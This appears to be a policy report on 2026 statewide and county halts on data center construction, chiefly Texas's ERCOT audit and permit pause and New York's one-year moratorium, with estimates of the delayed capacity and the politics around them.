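Under a statewide halt, a developer refused by one county can't turn to a neighbouring one. The halt stops well-prepared projects as well as speculative ones, because even developers with land, money and local support need state permits or a grid connection. By early September 2026, only New York and Texas had such a halt, according to Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026). Texas matters far more to AI than New York does. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a CNN estimate that a quarter of the country's planned AI infrastructure is due to be built in Texas.

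### The Texas order of 3 August

Heatmap Pro recorded no cancellations in Texas in 2025, when the state was still courting the industry. That November, Governor Greg Abbott called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" during a visit by Google's chief executive. By August 2026, residents across the state were fighting projects, and a University of Texas poll cited by Bickerton found that 57% of registered voters opposed a data center in their community. Abbott, a Republican, was up for re-election in November 2026.

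Abbott first sought to impose conditions on data centers. On 10 June he told the Public Utility Commission (PUC), which regulates electricity, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the main grid, to make data centers pay in full for the electrical infrastructure they need, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). The Real Deal's *Abbott targets data centers with surprise push for statewide regulations* (2026) reported that he also asked the Legislature to require closed-loop cooling and annual reports in 2027 and to end sales tax exemptions.

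The August order went further, requiring regulators to audit every data center in ERCOT's connection process before any could move forward and to deny a connection to any project that failed, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Developers had to disclose their tax breaks, power use, water use, cooling methods, owners and plans to limit effects on neighbours. Abbott justified the audit by pointing to data centers that had not answered an earlier PUC survey on water and power, according to Cobler's *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (2026). ERCOT was then tracking more than 1,800 requests totaling 474 GW, over five times the grid's record demand and up from about 410 GW in April.

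The order covered much less than those figures suggest. It did not affect data centers already operating, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. The Texas Tribune had identified 335 of those. The order applied only to projects seeking a connection through ERCOT, so it left out campuses that generate all their own power and those in parts of Texas served by other grids. ERCOT told regulators that 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers, would go through the audit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’*. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) found that many others fell outside the directive.

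For the projects it covered, the order interrupted ERCOT's new plan for allocating power, which was to study large projects in groups instead of one at a time, starting with a group called Batch Zero. The study was for projects seeking at least 75 megawatts that had made certain financial commitments, according to Argus Media. ERCOT was due to tell developers on 7 August whether they qualified, and to allocate power by spring 2027. *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026) reported that officials estimated that up to 200 GW could qualify and that 65 GW of that was the most likely to be built by 2032. ERCOT postponed the study on the day of Abbott's order.

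#### Criticism of the audit

Abbott set no end date for the pause. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, told Webb that it "could be for one day". Adrian Shelley of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "another Band-Aid". Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that policy watchers also doubted the pause would do much to curb growth, because Abbott had given few details and the industry was eager to support it. One observer told The Texas Tribune that such announcements would "look differently" after the election.

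Developers' behaviour supports the critics, since companies rarely endorse rules that would end their business. Patel (2026) reported in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* that within a week, the data center company Skybox and the bitcoin miner Mara had joined a growing group of operators that accepted Abbott's standards. ERCOT had also planned to check several proposals before Abbott's directive changed the timetable and added requirements, according to Cobler (2026) in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*. Some of the delay might therefore have happened without the directive.

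But on 20 August ERCOT said it would finish the audit in December and that no large data center would win approval before the midterm elections, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that officials also warned the pause could affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast and reliability assessment.

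#### The permit halt and the election

On 21 September, Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits. He told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to issue no air pollution or stormwater permits to data center projects until the state had completed its grid and water audits. This also covered developers that the August order had missed. Nearly half of the gas-plant capacity proposed in Texas would power data centers directly, according to the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL, 2026). It found that efforts to control large grid users had pushed developers off the grid, where environmental permits are the state's main form of control.

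The agency struggled to enforce the halt. In October, the watchdog groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance noticed that some construction permits were still going through. TCEQ suspended those permits and then disabled its online filing system (Foxhall, 2026, *TCEQ shuts down permit filing system amid data center dispute*). Developers had to submit paper applications for staff to review.

Abbott lost to Hinojosa on 3 November. Ten days later, his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and TCEQ resumed normal reviews, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The permit halt had lasted less than eight weeks. Public Citizen objected that TCEQ was issuing permits before communities had seen the findings, and called on TCEQ's commissioners to resign.

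The grid audit was still unfinished in early December. ERCOT had first expected to audit 250 to 300 projects, but the audit grew to 465, and 93% of them had answered its questions about community impacts. ERCOT was due to send its full findings to the PUC on 10 December, and the commissioners were due to discuss them on 17 December. Abbott had made new grid connections conditional on the completed audit, so developers had to wait at least until it was finished.

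Hinojosa may start a new pause soon afterwards. She takes office on 19 January 2027, alongside a Democratic majority in the Texas House, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). Foxhall reported in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (2026) that Hinojosa has pledged to stop new approvals until the Legislature passes what she calls "real protections". The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, responded that its members would keep building.

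The Texas Legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years, for up to 140 days. If it passes a law before the session ends on 31 May, the pause could last a few months. Otherwise, Hinojosa would have to call a special session, drop the condition or keep approvals on hold until 2029. She would also need cooperation from PUC and TCEQ commissioners whom Abbott appointed to six-year terms.

### How much capacity a Texas halt could delay

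The Texas order is more likely than a zoning fight to delay a data center's opening because it lengthens the wait for power.

A halt in Texas could delay roughly 5 to 11 GW of capacity a year. The higher figure spreads ERCOT's 65 GW over the six years to 2032. The lower figure assumes that Texas gets a quarter of the 21 GW a year that 451 Research expects nationwide. The table shows how far behind schedule Texas would be if every project opened late by the full length of the halt.

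| Halt on grid approvals | At 5 GW a year | At 11 GW a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August to 17 December 2026 | 2 GW | 4 GW |
| 3 August 2026 to 31 May 2027 | 4 GW | 9 GW |
| One full year | 5 GW | 11 GW |

Even the shortest halt could therefore delay more capacity than cancellations removed nationwide in nine months, which the middle estimate puts at 1.8 GW. But a halt would only delay the capacity in the table, whereas the cancellations were permanent. The table also overstates the delay, because some projects would have been late anyway and others can generate their own power. ERCOT's figure may include factories and other large power users too. Most of the effect would come in 2028 or later, since Batch Zero projects were not due to receive power allocations until spring 2027.

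A separate dispute over transmission lines could last longer than the audit. On 31 July, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick and state senator Charles Schwertner, both Republicans, urged the PUC to reject applications for $33 billion of extra-high-voltage lines. Webb reported that the lines could supply oil and gas operations as well as data centers. If the PUC rejected the applications, a developer that passed the audit might still wait years for power.

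A long halt would affect some companies much more than others. According to Bickerton, analysts at Baird named Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies it could hurt. SpaceX's AI business had looked at several Texas sites by July, before the company proposed its Arizona campus. It may have wanted sites in both states, and there is no evidence that the Texas order influenced its choice of Arizona.

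### New York's one-year pause

New York acted three weeks before Texas. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, which pauses state environmental permits for data centers that "consume or can consume" at least 50 megawatts, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state* (2026). Because of the words "can consume", a developer cannot avoid the order by promising to run a larger facility at low power. The order exempts facilities for manufacturing, research, education and health care, according to RCBJ's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers*.

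The pause lasts up to one year, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026), so it should end by 14 July 2027 unless the governor extends it. ECOS's *New York governor issues first statewide moratorium on large scale data centers* reports that the state's Department of Public Service must meanwhile prepare a generic environmental impact statement. This is a single study of the effects that large data centers have in common, including energy demand, water, air quality and noise, and is meant to give companies consistent standards. By late September the state had released new guidelines, according to a local news report cited by Data Center Watch.

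New York had nearly 12 GW of data center requests in its grid queue in May, more than 8 GW of which had arrived in 2025. The capacity SemiAnalysis thinks the order has delayed is about 8% of that queue. This seems plausible, since most developers in a queue that new are probably not ready to build. The order pauses permits but not grid studies, so a developer still several years from a grid connection may lose no time.

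### Maine's veto and the states that may follow

Maine almost acted before either state. Lawmakers passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it, according to *Data Center Pushback Hit Record Levels in Early 2026, Report Says* (Stark, 2026). Overriding a veto in Maine takes two-thirds of each chamber, and the bill never became law, so New York's order in July was the first statewide moratorium. Data Center Watch gave a different account in its first-quarter summary, writing that Maine "came within one House vote" of a statewide ban, which may describe where the bill stood at the end of March.

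At least 15 states had moratorium bills by September, but Heatmap News thought few if any could pass soon. It named New Hampshire, Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Oklahoma as states where a pause might gain momentum over the next year or two.

It rated New Hampshire the most likely. Governor Kelly Ayotte, a Republican, said in August that siting a data center there did "not make any sense at all", and planned to put a moratorium in her next budget proposal. The state has almost no data centers, so a moratorium would add to the number of closed states without removing much capacity. Heatmap Pro's database contained only two contested projects there, both cancelled, although a developer was studying a former coal plant in Bow.

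At the end of August, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, called for a statewide pause on new data centers because of the strain on the grid and cuts to the state's water supply, but an attorney general cannot impose one alone. JLL finds that most construction is in newer markets, including Ohio, so a halt there would affect many projects.

### Counties that act before a project arrives

Local governments have adopted longer halts than the states, often when no data center application was pending. Santa Fe County's moratorium lasts until the end of December 2027. The one in Independence County, Arkansas, runs through 2031 and will outlast most waits for a grid connection. One Kentucky county became the first in the state to ban data center construction permanently, according to a September report in the Kentucky Lantern that Data Center Watch cites.

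These halts remove little capacity where no developer wanted to build. A county that has never received a proposal may lack the power lines or fiber developers need. Some measures also have no legal force. A week after Abbott's order, the city council in Jefferson, Texas, passed a resolution that opposed data centers and called for further study but did not ban them.

The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September to pause new data center applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Loudoun is the center of the Northern Virginia market, the largest in the world, so developers lose sites they would have used. The vote may have little effect on the capacity that opens this decade, because it covered new applications and developers there already face long waits for power.

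### Ballot measures and plans for 2027

By late September, Data Center Watch had counted 17 data center ballot measures that had advanced in the 2026 election cycle and ten that had not. Ballotpedia listed 41 measures for 3 November, and Bickerton reports that voters backed some kind of restriction or ban in the vast majority of them. Bickerton gives no separate result for the 17. Thirteen of the 41 sought to encourage data centers, so voters probably rejected some of those as well as approving most of the restrictions.

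The results are stronger evidence than a poll because voters were deciding on actual rules. But they are not a national sample, since campaigners are most likely to put a restriction on the ballot where opposition is already strong.

It is harder to tell whether data centers decided the elections for office. In September, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently affected the outcome. After the election, a Newsweek analysis cited by Bickerton found that members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose than those who opposed them. The midterms went badly for Republicans, so party could explain some of the difference. Hinojosa campaigned heavily on the issue and became the first Democrat to win the Texas governorship in more than 35 years, but a poll had put her only one point behind Abbott before he announced the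 audit.

State legislators will still draw lessons from these results when they meet in 2027. In Texas, Abbott's June proposals and Hinojosa's programme overlap on who should pay for power, how data centers use water, and whether they should receive tax breaks. Hinojosa's terms are stricter, and she would end all subsidies, ban nondisclosure agreements and require union labour. Companies would have to prove that households will not pay more for electricity or water, even through hidden costs. Any water contract that threatened a community's supply would become unenforceable.

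The water clause could cost developers the most. They can budget for higher wages or a larger power bill, but lenders may hesitate to finance a campus that could lose its water in a drought. Closed-loop cooling would reduce that risk.

### Efforts to keep states open

In 2025 the White House directed federal agencies to process permits for data centers and related power infrastructure more quickly, Stark reported. The directive helps when a project needs a federal decision, for example on a pipeline or federal land. It does not let agencies rezone farmland in Indiana or force New York to issue an air permit. Federal regulators also have little authority over ERCOT, because its grid lies almost entirely within Texas.

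Federal decisions can also be slow, as the review of Project Jupiter's gas pipeline showed. Congress would probably have to pass a law to override state moratoriums, and members would have to vote for data centers just after an election in which voters had backed restrictions. Building on the land the Energy Department has offered avoids some local controls, but the offer covers only four sites.

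Trump has so far talked about working around reluctant states rather than overruling them. After Hinojosa's victory, he said he would work with states that want the projects, according to The Dispute Index. Some places do want them, including Lea County, New Mexico, which approved its bonds for Google's project about two weeks after the midterms.

Texas continued to welcome some parts of the AI industry during the pause. In August, Abbott announced a $16.8 billion SpaceX chip plant in Grimes County. Texas cities and counties are also forgoing $1 billion in local taxes on data centers in exchange for minimal job guarantees, according to The Gilmer Mirror. TCEQ denied every request to challenge three air permits for Project Matador, a planned AI campus near Amarillo with its own power plants. Public Citizen, which opposed the project, reported in *TCEQ Dismisses Community Concerns* that the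 decision cleared the way for construction.

Some in the industry argue that many smaller, less conspicuous data centers connected by fibre would provoke less resistance than one enormous campus, Stark reported. Smaller sites would also fall below New York's 50-megawatt threshold and ERCOT's 75-megawatt one. Small sites might work for answering users' questions, but training a leading model across many of them would be much harder.

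### Whether the halts stop building or set conditions

The statewide halts are tied to an audit or new rules, and the longest halts apply only to single counties.

| Place | What officials stopped | How long | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Large grid connections through ERCOT | Since 3 August 2026, no end date | A completed audit, unless Hinojosa starts a new pause |
| Texas | State environmental permits | 21 September to 13 November 2026 | Already resumed |
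| New York | State environmental permits at 50 megawatts or more | Up to one year from 14 July 2026 | New state rules, or the end of the year |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | New construction | 18 months from 30 June 2026 | New land-use rules, or the end of the 18 months |
| Independence County, Arkansas | New data centers | Through 2031 | Expiry or repeal |
| One Kentucky county | Data center construction | Permanent | Repeal |

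So far, New York and Texas have mainly used their halts to set conditions. Both states want developers to protect households from higher bills and account for their water use, and both have continued processes through which projects can again be approved. Hyperscalers can usually afford such conditions, but speculative developers may not. A state that settles who pays for power could make building easier by removing one of residents' main objections.

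This could change if temporary halts keep getting renewed. A developer can plan around a one-year pause with a known end date, but it cannot easily order turbines or sign a lease if approvals depend on a law that nobody has written. New York has set a limit of one year, but Hinojosa, who will govern the state where developers plan to build the most, has not set a limit.
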